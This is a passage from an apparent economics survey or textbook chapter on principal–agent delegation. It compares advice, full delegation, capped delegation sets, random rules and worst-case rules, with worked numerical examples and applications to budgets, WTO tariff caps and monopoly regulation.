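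Suppose the expert's information is right 70 per cent of the time, and a successful pool is worth 0.4 to the city, against 1 for a successful bridge. Even when his information favours the pool, the pool's expected value is 0.28 and the bridge's is 0.30. So the city would choose the bridge whatever he said, which makes his advice useless. Full delegation is worse, because he would build something however much it cost.

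Chiba and Leong also consider letting the adviser name a project, which the city must then either build or reject in favour of building nothing. If he valued the pool at 0.4, as the city does, he would always name the bridge, because the city will pay more for it, and his information would again be lost. If he values a successful pool at between about 1.1 and 5.8 times a successful bridge, he names whichever his information favours, because his liking for the pool cancels his incentive to pander towards the bridge. The city's expected payoff is then 14 per cent higher than under advice. Above about 8.2 times, he always names the pool, and the city gets only 16 per cent of what it would under advice.

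As the adviser's preferences move away from the city's, this limited form of delegation is therefore at first no better than advice, then better, and then much worse. The city gains from the adviser's bias only because it can still refuse to build, so the result does not extend to full delegation, which is never the best of the three arrangements while the adviser ignores the cost.

### When lying is costly

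An agent may dislike lying or fear an audit, and laboratory subjects often report more honestly than the theory predicts. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) analyses an agent whose penalty for lying grows with the distance between his report and the truth. He still exaggerates, but the principal can work out the true state from his report when that state is in the lower part of the scale.

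Suppose the agent in the uniform-quadratic model also loses k(m − θ)² when he reports m in state θ. If the principal can decode his reports, exaggerating slightly more moves the decision towards the one he wants, which raises his payoff by 2b per unit. It also increases his loss from lying, by 2k per unit times the amount he is already exaggerating. The two effects balance when he exaggerates by about b/k, so the principal subtracts this amount and learns the state.

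Near the top of the scale, the expert runs out of room to exaggerate, so the principal can no longer infer the exact state from his report. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, the expert reveals every state below about 0.93 and gives the same report for all higher states. The principal's expected loss is about 0.00003, compared with 0.0025 under delegation and 0.0159 with cheap talk.

The decision-maker learns less when the penalty for lying, k, is smaller. At k = 0.1, the expert reveals states below about 0.55 exactly and reports only which of two intervals the others fall in. Her expected loss is 0.0031, and delegation is slightly better again. But for any fixed k, the part of the scale he reports only in intervals shrinks in proportion to the bias b, so the loss from advice eventually falls with b³, while the loss from delegation falls only with b². If the penalty for lying does not shrink along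 with the bias, advice is therefore better at the smallest biases, which is the opposite of Dessein's result.

### Better advice or worse delegation

Advice becomes more precise when lying is costly or there are only two options, while delegation is unaffected. With two options, an uninformed principal can do as well by asking as by delegating, but no better, because she follows the agent's preferences either way. When lying is costly, she can do better by asking, because she learns most states exactly and then chooses the decision she prefers. Advice also improves if the agent's ignorance makes him want what the principal wants. It can improve, too, when the agent has to persuade the principal. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an agent who chooses what to learn may gather information that is as useful to the principal as to himself.

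Delegation is worse when the principal has her own information or a valuable outside option. If she knows more than the agent, delegation wastes some of her knowledge even when their preferences almost coincide. An outside option that the agent ignores affects the choice only if it is valuable enough. In Che and colleagues' example, advice and delegation are equally good when the option is worth 5 or less, and she should refuse to delegate only when it is worth more than 6. Uncertainty about the agent's bias can also make advice better than delegation.

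If the exception improves advice, the principal can keep the decision and ask the expert. If it instead makes delegation worse, she may still want to delegate in some cases, as head office could when its own score was inconclusive.

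## Limiting what the agent may choose

A principal who can commit can also let the agent decide within limits, for example by allowing the division manager any budget up to £9 million. The decisions she permits form his *delegation set*. Under *interval delegation*, the set has no gaps and usually contains every decision up to a cap.

### Why every fixed rule is a delegation set

Suppose head office commits to a formula that turns the manager's request into a budget. It might promise to grant four fifths of whatever he asks for, or to round his request down to the nearest million. The manager knows the formula, so he works out which budgets it can produce, picks the one he likes best and sends the request that leads to it. If he can ask for any amount, the four-fifths formula leaves him as free as he would be without it. The rounding formula is the same as letting him choose any whole number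 of millions. Only the set of budgets that a formula can produce affects the outcome, so a principal who uses no randomness and makes no payments has nothing to choose except a delegation set. (If she could pay the manager less when he asked for more, two formulas that produced the same budgets could give him different incentives.)

Full delegation and advice are both equivalent to letting the agent choose from a set of decisions. Under full delegation, the set contains every decision. With b = 0.05, the most informative advice leads to a decision of 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733, and the principal could get the same result by committing to let the agent choose among those three numbers. The best delegation set is therefore at least as good for her as full delegation or advice.

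Melumad and Shibano worked out in 1991 how the decision can vary with the state when the agent may choose only from a permitted set. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) compares the possible patterns to escalators and stairs. On an escalator, the agent gets the decision he wants, which rises with the state. On a stair, the decision stays the same over a range of states, and it can jump to a higher stair only at a state where the agent is indifferent between the two decisions.

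### The best cap in the uniform case

Under a cap c, the agent chooses θ + b if the cap allows it and c if it does not, so the cap binds in states above c − b. Moving it slightly changes the decision only in those states. The principal should therefore set the cap at the decision she would make if she knew only that the state was above c − b, which is the average of those states. In the uniform case that average lies halfway between c − b and 1, so

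c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

This cap binds in states above 1 − 2b. In lower states the principal loses b², as under full delegation. When it binds, the state can lie anywhere in a range of width 2b with the cap at its centre, so her expected loss there is (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − 4b³/3.

At b = 0.1 the best cap is 0.9, and her loss is 0.0087 instead of 0.01.

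| Bias b | Best cap | Share of states in which the agent is free | Loss with the cap | Loss from full delegation | Loss from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.0293 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.0540 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
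| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The agent's decisions range from b, which he chooses in state 0, to the cap at 1 − b. A larger bias shrinks this range from both ends. At b = 1/2, the lowest decision he wants is 1/2, which the principal would choose without him, so she has no reason to give him discretion.

The cap reduces the principal's loss from full delegation by a fraction 4b/3. That is only 7 per cent at b = 0.05, so a principal with a nearly unbiased agent loses little by not setting a cap. When b is between 0.289 and 0.5, an uninformed decision is better for her than full delegation, and delegation with a cap is better than either. She must know b to set the cap correctly.

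Caps are common in practice. Alonso and Matouschek point out that capital budgeting rules often let junior managers decide on small investments and leave larger ones to senior managers.

### When the principal should leave a gap

The derivation gives the best cap but does not show that a cap is the best delegation set. The principal might do better by also forbidding some decisions in the middle of the range.

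Suppose she removes every decision within a small distance h of the one the agent would choose in state t. If he wanted something in the lower half of this gap, he now settles for its lower edge, which is closer to what she wants. If he wanted something in the upper half, he moves to the upper edge, which is further away. When the two cases are equally likely, his average bias does not change, but his decisions now follow the state less closely, so the gap hurts her. When the lower states are more likely, the gap also reduces his average bias. If f is the density of the state at t and f′ its slope, the gap changes her expected loss by approximately

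(2h³/3)(f + b f′).

In the expression f + b f′, the first term is the loss from less precise decisions. The second is the effect on the average bias, which is negative where the density f is falling. A small gap therefore hurts the principal when the sum is positive and helps her when it is negative.

Alonso and Matouschek gave a general condition for interval delegation to be optimal in *Optimal Delegation*, where losses are quadratic and the bias may vary with the state. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, derive it as a special case of their own. Write β(θ) for the bias in state θ and F(θ) for the probability that the state is no higher than θ, and measure states so that the agent's preferred decision rises one for one with them. Then

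F(θ) + β(θ) f(θ)

must never fall as θ rises through the range in which the agent is free. With a constant bias, the slope of this expression is f + b f′, so the condition is the one that rules out small gaps. In words, higher states may be less likely than lower ones, but their likelihood must not fall too fast relative to the bias.

A second condition applies to the states in which the cap binds. Suppose the principal also allowed one decision above the cap. The agent would take it in every state above some t, and in state t his preferred decision, t + b, would be halfway between the cap and the new option. The principal would gain from adding the option if the average state above t were greater than t + b. A cap is therefore optimal only if that average is no greater than t + b at every t where the cap binds. Amador and Bagwell show that, with quadratic losses and an upward bias, the two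 conditions together are necessary and sufficient for a cap to be optimal.

The uniform distribution satisfies the condition because its density is flat, and so does any distribution whose density rises. Martimort and Semenov had already found a sufficient condition for the constant-bias case in 2006. Alonso and Matouschek note in *Relational Delegation* that the condition holds for any distribution with a smooth density once the bias is small enough.

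The condition can fail when the bias is larger. Suppose that the right budget lies in the lower half of the range in nine years out of ten, that all budgets within each half are equally likely, and that b = 0.1. The best cap is still 0.9, and with it head office loses 0.0097. But the density drops from 1.8 to 0.2 at the midpoint, so F + b f falls by 0.16 there. Leaving a gap in the allowed budgets should therefore help.

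Suppose head office also forbids budgets between 0.44 and 0.76. In state 0.5 the manager wants 0.6, halfway between these limits, so he chooses 0.44 in states from 0.34 to 0.5 and 0.76 in states from 0.5 to 0.66. The ban therefore lowers his budget in 29 per cent of years and raises it in 3 per cent. Head office's loss falls to 0.0084. If the range runs to £10 million, he may spend up to £4.4 million, or between £7.6 million and £9 million. A manager who needs slightly more than £4.4 million then has to make do with £4.4 million.

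If f + b f′ is negative everywhere, widening a gap keeps helping the principal until only one decision is left. Alonso and Matouschek illustrate this with a truncated exponential distribution, in which the density falls at a constant proportional rate as the state rises. When the bias is larger than the distribution's scale parameter, the principal should ignore the agent and choose the average state. They suggest that the rigid rules that large firms are often criticised for may sometimes be a sensible response to this problem.

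### When the disagreement varies with the state

A gap in the delegation set can also help when all states are equally likely, if the principal's preferred decision changes much more with the state than the agent's does. Suppose he wants θ and she wants 3θ − 1. They agree when θ is 1/2, but he wants a higher decision than she does in lower states and a lower one in higher states. Her best delegation set has two decisions, −0.25 and 1.25, both more extreme than any he would choose if unrestricted. He takes the lower one in states below 1/2 and the higher one above, and her expected loss is 0.19, compared with 0.33 under full delegation. Melumad and Shibano found that such a two-point set is optimal when her preferred decision changes more than twice as much with the state as his does, provided she wants less than he does in the lowest state and more in the highest.

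Amador and colleagues prove that some optimal sets contain both a gap and ranges in which the agent may choose freely. In one of their examples, the agent again wants the decision to equal θ, while the principal wants 0 in any state below 3/8 and 1 in any state above 5/8, and her preferred decision rises steeply between those two states. She should let him choose any decision from 0 to 0.073 or from 0.927 to 1, but nothing in between.

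Amador and Bagwell do not require quadratic losses, which earlier results mostly relied on. They consider an agent who always wants more than the principal because he ignores some downside that depends only on the decision. A cap that is right on average for the states in which it binds is optimal if the density of states never falls and his payoff is never more than twice as sharply curved as hers. The curvature matters because a gap in the permitted decisions hurts her less when she minds imprecise decisions less.

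All of this takes the agent's knowledge as given. Ball and Gao (2024) study a gap that gives him a reason to acquire it.

### Finitely many states

When there are only a few possible states, a cap can be a very poor choice. Suppose the right size for a plant is 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely, and the manager's bias is 0.3. With the best cap, which is 1, he chooses 0.3, 0.8 and 1, and head office loses 0.06 on average. If head office instead offers him only 0.033, 0.567 and 1.033, its average loss falls to 0.0022.

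The agent wants 0.3 in the lowest state, exactly halfway between the first two options, so he is indifferent between them. In the middle state, he is likewise indifferent between the second and third options. The model assumes that he takes the lower option when indifferent. The principal sets each option slightly higher than she would like because this is the least harmful way for her to stop him from moving up a step. Her top option is higher than she would want in any state.

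Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, analyse the general case with equally likely, evenly spaced states. The agent never gets his preferred decision except by coincidence, whereas under a cap in the uniform model he gets it in every low state. The principal has to exclude intermediate decisions so that the agent cannot compromise. Anesi and Seidmann compare this restriction with the instructions American judges give to juries. A jury that suspects murder but cannot agree on it might settle for a lesser charge, so the judge tells the jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

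As the number of states grows, the gaps close and the optimal set converges to the interval in the continuous model. So the two models are consistent, but a principal should not assume a cap is right when the agent can distinguish only a few cases.

Anesi and Seidmann also find that a less expert agent can be better for the principal, including in the continuous model. When b = 0.2, the best cap on a fully informed agent leaves her with a loss of 0.0293. If he could tell only whether the state was above or below 1/2, she could let him choose between 0.25 and 0.75. In the lower half he would want 0.45 on average, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so he would choose as she wishes. Her loss would be 0.0208. She would not need to commit to these options, because they are the decisions she would make after hearing his honest advice.

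### When random rules help

A principal could also commit to a partly random rule. For example, she could make the final amount uncertain when the agent makes a large request, so that asking for more is less attractive to him. With quadratic losses, a variance of v in the decision adds v to each party's expected loss, so this deterrent hurts her as much as it hurts him. Kovác and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, show that under quadratic losses and a regularity condition on the distribution and the bias, the best rule has no randomness. The uniform model with a constant bias meets this condition, so the cap at 1 − b remains optimal even when random rules are allowed.

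Randomness can help the principal if the agent fears large errors more than she does. *Stochastic Mechanisms In Settings Without Monetary Transfers* (2006), the working paper that preceded the article, contains an example in which random rules bring the principal as close as she likes to the result she would get if she had the agent's information herself.

A simple case shows how this is possible. Her loss is still squared, but the agent's loss is the fourth power of the distance from his preferred decision. She promises to adopt whatever state he reports, except that with a tiny probability p she will miss it by a distance L, in either direction. This adds about pL² to her expected loss and about pL⁴ to his. If she makes L larger and p smaller so that pL⁴ stays the same, the threat remains just as strong for him, while the expected loss it adds for her shrinks towards zero.

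For him to report honestly, the expected penalty must rise with his report at a rate of 4b³, which offsets his gain from exaggerating slightly. With b = 0.1 and L = 10, a penalty probability of at most four in ten million is enough. Her expected loss is then about 0.00002, compared with 0.0087 under the best cap.

But L = 10 is ten times the range of sensible decisions. If budgets run up to £10 million, head office would have to promise to miss the right budget by £100 million on very rare occasions, and the manager would have to believe it. The result depends on extreme decisions being available and on a degree of commitment that few organisations could have.

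### Tariff caps

Members of the World Trade Organization mostly agree to keep their tariff on a product below a ceiling, called the bound tariff, rather than to set an exact tariff. Amador and Bagwell use delegation theory to explain why an agreement might take this form.

In their model, the principal is the two governments when they negotiate to maximise their joint welfare. The agent is the importing government later, once it knows how much political pressure it faces from domestic producers. The state is the weight γ it gives to those producers' profits. A tariff lowers the price foreign exporters receive. The importing government ignores this harm, so it wants a higher tariff than the two governments would jointly choose. Payments play little part because WTO rules do not require governments to compensate each other in money, and governments rarely do so to settle disputes.

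In a version with linear supply and demand, the importing government's preferred tariff is

(8γ − 5)/(4(17 − 2γ)),

and the jointly best tariff is

4(γ − 1)/(25 − 4γ).

When γ = 1, so that producers get no extra weight, the government wants a tariff of 0.05, while the jointly best tariff is zero. At γ = 7/4, both tariffs equal 1/6, which is high enough to stop all trade. The bias therefore shrinks as the state γ rises, but it is constant in the standard model.

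Suppose γ is equally likely to take any value between 1 and 1.6. The best cap is then 0.094, about 16 per cent of the free-trade price. It binds when γ is above 1.3. At lower values, the government sets the tariff it wants, which is between 0.05 and the cap. At the highest pressure, when γ is 1.6, the government wants a tariff of 0.141, and the jointly best tariff is 0.129, also above the cap. The negotiators accept a cap that is too strict in such cases because a looser one would allow tariffs that are too high in others.

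Amador and Bagwell prove that no other delegation set improves on the cap in this version if the density of γ satisfies

f + (7/4 − γ) f′ ≥ 0

and high pressure is likely enough. The expression has the same form as f + b f′, but b is replaced by a term that shrinks as the pressure rises. A cap remains optimal even if the agreement can permit higher tariffs in return for wasteful paperwork. If governments could compensate each other and little of the money were lost on the way, they could do better than a cap.

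The model also explains why many WTO members charge tariffs below their ceilings, a pattern known as binding overhang. In the example this happens half the time, because the ceiling has to leave room for years of high pressure. Actual overhang is large. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate by Bouët and Laborde that world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the ceilings.

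Overhang alone is weak evidence for the theory, since it also appears in models where governments use simple ceilings because detailed contracts are costly to write. Beshkar, Bond and Rho tested a more specific prediction, that small countries should have higher caps and more frequent overhang, and found empirical support for it. Small countries have less influence over world prices, so their tariffs harm foreigners less and their bias is smaller.

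Bagwell and Amador (2019) apply the same theory to the limits that a legislature places on its own negotiators. Their paper, *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, studies American legislation since the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934.

### Regulating a monopolist

Alonso and Matouschek apply the theory to a regulator who cannot pay or tax a monopolist based on what it reports. The regulator can only decide which prices to allow, and a price cap is an obvious option.

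A cap may leave the firm no discretion at all. Suppose demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a price of £1, and the firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60p. The regulator wants the price to equal the cost, but without a cap the firm charges a price halfway between its cost and £1, which is 50p to 80p. A cap of 70p would bind when the cost is above 40p. The average cost in those cases is 50p, so the cap is 20p too high. A cap of 60p would bind when the cost is above 20p. The average cost is then 40p, so the cap is again 20p too high. The regulator should keep lowering the cap until it binds whatever the cost, and then set it at the average cost of 30p.

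The firm's private information does not help the regulator here because the firm raises its price by only half of any cost increase. The single price also forces the firm to sell at a loss whenever its cost is above 30p. If the firm could refuse to serve the market, the regulator would have to allow a higher price.

### Delegating the right to write contracts

In the models so far, the agent picks a number. Many organisations also let an agent negotiate with outsiders on their behalf and choose which contracts to offer. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies a principal who cannot talk to the outsider and can only restrict which menus of contracts the agent may offer.

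They compare this with a central scheme in which the principal communicates directly with both the agent and the outsider. She can achieve the same outcomes through the agent if the outsider would still take part and choose honestly after learning everything the agent knows. This extra condition is needed because the menu can reveal the agent's information before the outsider chooses from it.

One of their applications is close to the budget example. A division buys goods from a supplier on behalf of its organisation. Only the division knows how valuable the goods are, only the supplier knows what they cost to produce, and the division is too willing to spend. The organisation should let the division offer any menu of contracts when the value of the goods is below a certain level, and limit the menu when the value is higher. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation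 need not inspect the menus. It can set a maximum price for each quantity and let the division offer any contracts below those prices. This extends the cap to an agent who chooses a menu of contracts rather than a single number. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) considers decisions with several dimensions more generally and gives conditions under which the best delegation set is convex, the equivalent of having no gaps.

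How much the principal loses by working through an agent depends on the task. A seller who reaches consumers through an intermediary need not lose anything. Thereze and Vaidya show that she can earn as much as an optimal auction between the intermediary and the consumer would by tying the resale price to the wholesale price and offering to buy back unsold goods. In dissolving a partnership, a central scheme can always give the asset to the partner who values it more if the two partners own similar shares. But if the principal has to let one partner make the offers to the other, no restriction on those offers guarantees this, whatever their shares.

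## Delegating when the agent's preferences are unknown

To set the best cap in the uniform case, 1 − b, the principal has to know how biased the agent is and how likely each state is. A head office with a new division manager in a new market may not know how strongly he prefers large budgets, whether he is too timid and prefers small ones, or how often the market will justify a large budget.

### What each kind of ignorance does

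Uncertainty about the direction of the bias can make advice much better. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want 0.2 more or 0.2 less than head office would, and only he knows which. If he asks for 0.5, the right budget is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, so head office's best choice is to grant 0.5. Because it grants what he asks for, he has no reason to distort his request. Head office departs from this only near the ends of the scale. A request above 0.8 can come only from a manager who wants too much, so head office sets 0.8, the average right budget across all such requests. Likewise, it sets 0.2 for any request below 0.2.

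The result is the same as if head office had committed to letting him choose anything between 0.2 and 0.8. Head office's expected loss is 0.0293, compared with 0.04 under full delegation and 0.0608 from advice when it knows the direction of his bias. With a bias of b either way, the expected loss from advice is b² − 4b³/3, so advice beats full delegation at every bias below 1/2. The finding that delegation beats advice when the bias is small therefore depends on the principal knowing which way the agent leans. Ottaviani noted that uncertainty about the bias can reverse the ranking. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) likewise finds, in contrast to Dessein, that a decision maker may do better to keep control and ask for advice.

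The example works only if upward and downward biases are equally likely. If head office thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the manager's bias was upward, it would subtract 0.04 from each request. The manager would then exaggerate, and his advice would become coarse again, much as if he had a known bias of 0.04.

Advice benefits less from uncertainty when only the size of the bias is unknown. If the bias is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, requests are on average too high by about 0.1. Head office therefore discounts them, and even an unbiased manager cannot communicate precisely. The expected loss is about 0.031 with advice and 0.02 with full delegation, where the loss is 0 if the manager is unbiased and 0.04 if the manager is biased.

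A principal who does not know how the state is distributed has more reason to delegate. If she asks for advice and receives a vague report, she has to judge which of the states it covers are likely. But her loss from fully delegating to an agent with a known bias does not depend on the distribution.

### One cap for two possible biases

Suppose head office keeps to a cap c but does not know whether the bias is 0 or 0.2. If it raises the cap slightly, it reduces its loss from an unbiased manager at a rate of (1 − c)², because he uses the extra room only when the firm needs it. With a biased manager, it gains the same amount in the highest states but also lets him overspend more often, which adds b² to the rate. The two effects balance when (1 − c)² equals the average of the squared biases, so

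c = 1 − √(½ × 0² + ½ × 0.2²) = 1 − 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.86.

If head office knew that the bias was 0.2, it would set the cap at 0.80.

| Cap | Head office's loss if he is unbiased | Its loss if he is biased | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0027 | 0.0293 | 0.0160 |
| 0.86 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 | 0.0154 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.0347 | 0.0173 |
| None | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |

The biased manager gains most from the looser cap, which stops him in 34 per cent of states instead of 40 and cuts his expected loss from 0.0213 to 0.0133. He benefits because head office allows for the possibility that he is unbiased. The unbiased manager also prefers a cap of 0.86 to one of 0.80, but he is worse off than if head office knew his preferences, because it would then not limit him at all. Head office gains on average, but loses slightly if the manager is biased.

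### Letting the agent choose his own limits

Head office might do better by offering the manager several delegation sets, since his choice among them could reveal his bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, works out when this helps. In the model, the manager knows his bias when he picks a set but learns the state only afterwards. All states are equally likely, the bias is independent of the state, and each party's loss is the distance between the decision made and the one that party prefers, raised to a power ℓ.

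If ℓ is 2 or more, offering every agent the same capped interval is optimal, regardless of how many biases are possible or how likely each one is. The standard model has ℓ = 2, so no menu improves on the cap of 0.86. If ℓ is below 2 and every possible bias is below 1/2, a menu that sorts agents by bias is better than a single interval.

The principal cannot separate more biased agents from less biased ones by offering a choice of caps alone. She would like to give the more biased agent the lower cap, but he wants a high cap more than the less biased agent does. She therefore has to pair the higher cap with something he dislikes, and a gap in the middle of the permitted range does this.

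Suppose losses are proportional to distance (ℓ = 1) and the bias is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal probability. The best common cap is 0.75, which gives the principal an average loss of 0.1763. She could instead offer a choice between two sets:

- any decision from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.75
- any decision from 0.4 to 0.74

The less biased agent picks the set with the gap because he values the low decisions. The more biased agent would rarely use those, and he accepts a slightly lower cap to avoid the gap. The principal gains from his lower cap, and the gap costs her nothing. It makes the less biased agent's errors range from 0 to 0.2 where they used to be exactly 0.1, but their average is unchanged. Her loss falls to 0.1755. (Tanner's own version of this example takes 0.70 as the best common cap, which is too low for these losses, but the argument works at 0.75 too.)

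With squared losses, the more variable errors would increase her loss by more than the lower cap reduces it. Tanner proves that, when ℓ is at least 2, filling in a gap helps the principal at least as much as it helps the agent, so she can replace any set with a gap with an interval that is better for her and no worse for him. Even in the example, the menu reduces her loss by less than half a per cent, so a single cap is a reasonable choice unless she can offer menus with almost no effort.

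### Linking many decisions

A principal who delegates many decisions to the same agent can protect herself without knowing his bias. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2014) assumes that she knows the distribution of the states and looks for the rule that gives her the highest expected payoff against the worst preferences the agent might have. Under the best rules, the agent behaves exactly as if he shared her preferences, whatever his own are.

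A teacher who grades a class is one example. If the school knows only that he wants better students to get higher grades, it should ask him to rank the students and fix in advance how many get each grade. If it also knows that he is too generous or too harsh by the same amount with every student, it can leave him more freedom and fix only the class average. For n decisions, his total loss is

Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ − b)² = Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2bΣ(aᵢ − θᵢ) + nb².

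Once the school has fixed the sum of the grades, he can change only the first term, which is the school's own loss, so he minimises it. This works for any b, positive or negative.

When the principal fixes the average decision, she can no longer adjust the total to the states. If the states are independent and uniform and she fixes the average at 1/2, her loss per decision is 1/(12n), where n is the number of decisions. With one decision the loss is 1/12, the same as if she had not consulted the agent. With three it is 0.0278, which is less than the 0.0293 she would lose under the best cap if she knew that b was 0.2. With ten it is 0.0083.

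Fixing the average does not protect against every kind of bias. Frankel points out in the 2011 working paper that a teacher who dislikes extremes could give everyone a B and still meet the target. If the school fears this, it should also fix the spread of the grades. This protection also depends on the states varying independently. If all ten of a firm's divisions boom or slump together, a fixed total is wrong for all of them, and the loss per decision is again 1/12.

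### When the distribution of the state is unknown

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) drop the assumption that the principal knows how likely each state is. She still knows the range of possible states and, in the papers' main models, the agent's bias. She judges a rule by her expected loss in the state where it does worst. The two teams developed the theory independently, and *Delegation without Priors* now combines their work.

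If the principal must choose a fixed delegation set, she can do no better than full delegation when b is at most 1/2, and should decide alone when b is larger. If the agent's choice depends on the state at all, in some state he will choose a decision at least b above the one she wants, and she will lose at least b². If his choice does not depend on the state, her best decision is 1/2, which can be wrong by 1/2, a loss of 1/4.

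A random rule can do better than any fixed set. He and colleagues give an example with b = 1/2, where every fixed set has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. Suppose the principal imposes a decision of 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The imposed decision does badly in high states and the agent's choice does badly in low ones, so the expected loss never exceeds 0.1875.

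The best rule reduces this to 0.166. It always offers a low default decision,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^{1 − 1/b}),

which is 0.408 when b = 1/2. It never offers anything between a₀ and 2b − a₀, here 0.592. With some probability it also offers an interval above this gap, with a floor and a ceiling drawn at random. Even in state 0 the agent wants 0.5, so he would abandon the default if he could move up a little. Because the gap leaves him nothing closer to 0.5 than the default, he stays there.

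In the budget example, head office would first announce the floor. The manager would either accept the routine budget or apply for more. If he applied, a lottery would decide whether he got the routine budget or could choose within the interval.

Randomness again discourages the agent from asking for too much. If the principal makes the outcome more uncertain in higher states, she can let the average decision rise with the state without tempting an agent in a low state to imitate one in a higher state. Under the best rule, the average rises until the state reaches 1 − b, and her loss is the same in every state up to that point. Above it, the average and the variance stay constant because more variance would hurt her too much.

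The best rule changes when the bias varies with the state in a known way. McGovern and colleagues find that if disagreement is small in low states and grows as the state rises, the principal should give the agent exactly what he wants in low states and randomise only in higher ones. They also consider an agent who wants more than the principal does in some states and less in others. If he overreacts to the state, she should let him have his way near the point where they agree. If he underreacts, she should randomise even at that point, because a guaranteed outcome there would tempt him to choose the middle too often.

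Unlike Frankel, they find that the principal gains nothing by linking several similar decisions if she does not know how their states are related. In the worst case, all the states coincide, as when every division booms at once. The two results do not conflict, because Frankel's principal knows the distribution of the states but not the agent's preferences. A firm should link decisions if it has good reason to think that their circumstances vary independently.

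### Why the largest bias is the one to plan for

He and colleagues also consider a principal who knows only that the bias lies between 0 and some maximum b. The best worst-case rule is then the one she would use if she knew the bias was b.

The proof compares two agents in the same state θ who choose from the same set. One has the maximum bias and chooses y. The other has a smaller bias b′ and chooses x, which is no higher than y. Since the second agent could have chosen y, x must be at least as close as y to his preferred decision, θ + b′. Expanding the squares gives

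(y − θ)² − (x − θ)² ≥ 2b′(y − x) ≥ 0,

so the principal loses no more from x than from y. This holds for every delegation set and every state, and therefore for any random choice among sets. It also holds if the bias is related to the state, for example if the manager becomes more ambitious in good years.

The last inequality requires b′ to be zero or positive. If the manager might want less than head office does, a rule designed for the largest upward bias does not give this guarantee. Under a cap of 0.80, a manager who always wants 0.3 too little would spend 0.3 too little in most states, because the cap would never constrain him. The guarantee also does not cover an actively hostile agent, a possibility that matters for AI systems.

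### What caution costs

Worst-case rules can be criticized for sacrificing ordinary results to guard against a state that may almost never occur. He and colleagues reply that the principal need not expect the worst case, and that the rule gives her a guarantee that holds whatever happens. Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on how much it worsens her results in ordinary cases. Their formula for the loss in each state can be used to calculate the average loss if all states are equally likely, and to compare it with the average loss under the ordinary cap at 1 − b.

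| Bias b | Worst-case loss, cap | Worst-case loss, random rule | Average loss, cap | Average loss, random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0098 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0393 | 0.0293 | 0.0379 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0815 | 0.0540 | 0.0770 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.1263 | 0.0747 | 0.1156 |

At b = 0.2, the random rule reduces the worst-case loss by 2 per cent and raises the average loss by 29 per cent. Few principals would accept that exchange unless they had strong reasons to doubt that high states were common. At b = 0.4, the rule reduces the worst-case loss by a fifth but raises the average loss by more than half. When the bias is small relative to the range of states, randomness barely reduces the worst-case loss. Carrasco and Moreira (2013), in *Robust decision-making*, had already found that with a constant bias and an unlimited range, the best worst-case rule is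 full delegation.

A cap at 1 − b does not increase the principal's worst-case loss. The principal loses b² in low states, as under full delegation, and b² in the highest state, where the cap is too low by b. A tighter cap would increase the worst-case loss. So when b is at most 1/2, a cautious principal who rules out lotteries can impose the cap of the uniform model, and will do better on average than under full delegation if the states turn out to be evenly spread.

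Planning for the largest bias also does little harm in the two-bias example, where a head office that sets the cap at 0.80 instead of 0.86 raises its average loss by less than 4 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that assume nothing about the distribution of the state.

He and colleagues also derive the distribution to which their rule is the best response. At b = 0.2, the average state is about 0.2, and states just above 0 are about 55 times as likely as states just below 0.8. A head office that finds this implausible for its own market knows something about the distribution and should use that knowledge. Even a little knowledge can change the best rule. In work they cite by Hu and Li and by Jia, the principal knows the average state but nothing else about the distribution, and the best rule is an interval or a random choice among intervals, with no gap.

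## Overruling, vetoes and the power to commit

The caps and menus of the last two sections work only if the principal sticks to them. If the agent expects her to overrule him, he inflates his choices, and delegation becomes advice again. With a bias of 0.1, her expected loss then rises from 0.0100 to 0.0308, and his from 0 to 0.0408. Both do better if she leaves his decisions alone, but each decision reveals the state to her, so she can gain 0.01 by changing the decision.

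### Authority on loan

Inside a firm, a boss's promise not to interfere is hard to enforce. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so only those at the top have formal authority, the recognised right to decide. In their phrase, a subordinate's decision rights are "loaned, not owned". The boss can still delegate informally through a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces. She keeps to it only because she would lose more later by breaking it than she would gain now.

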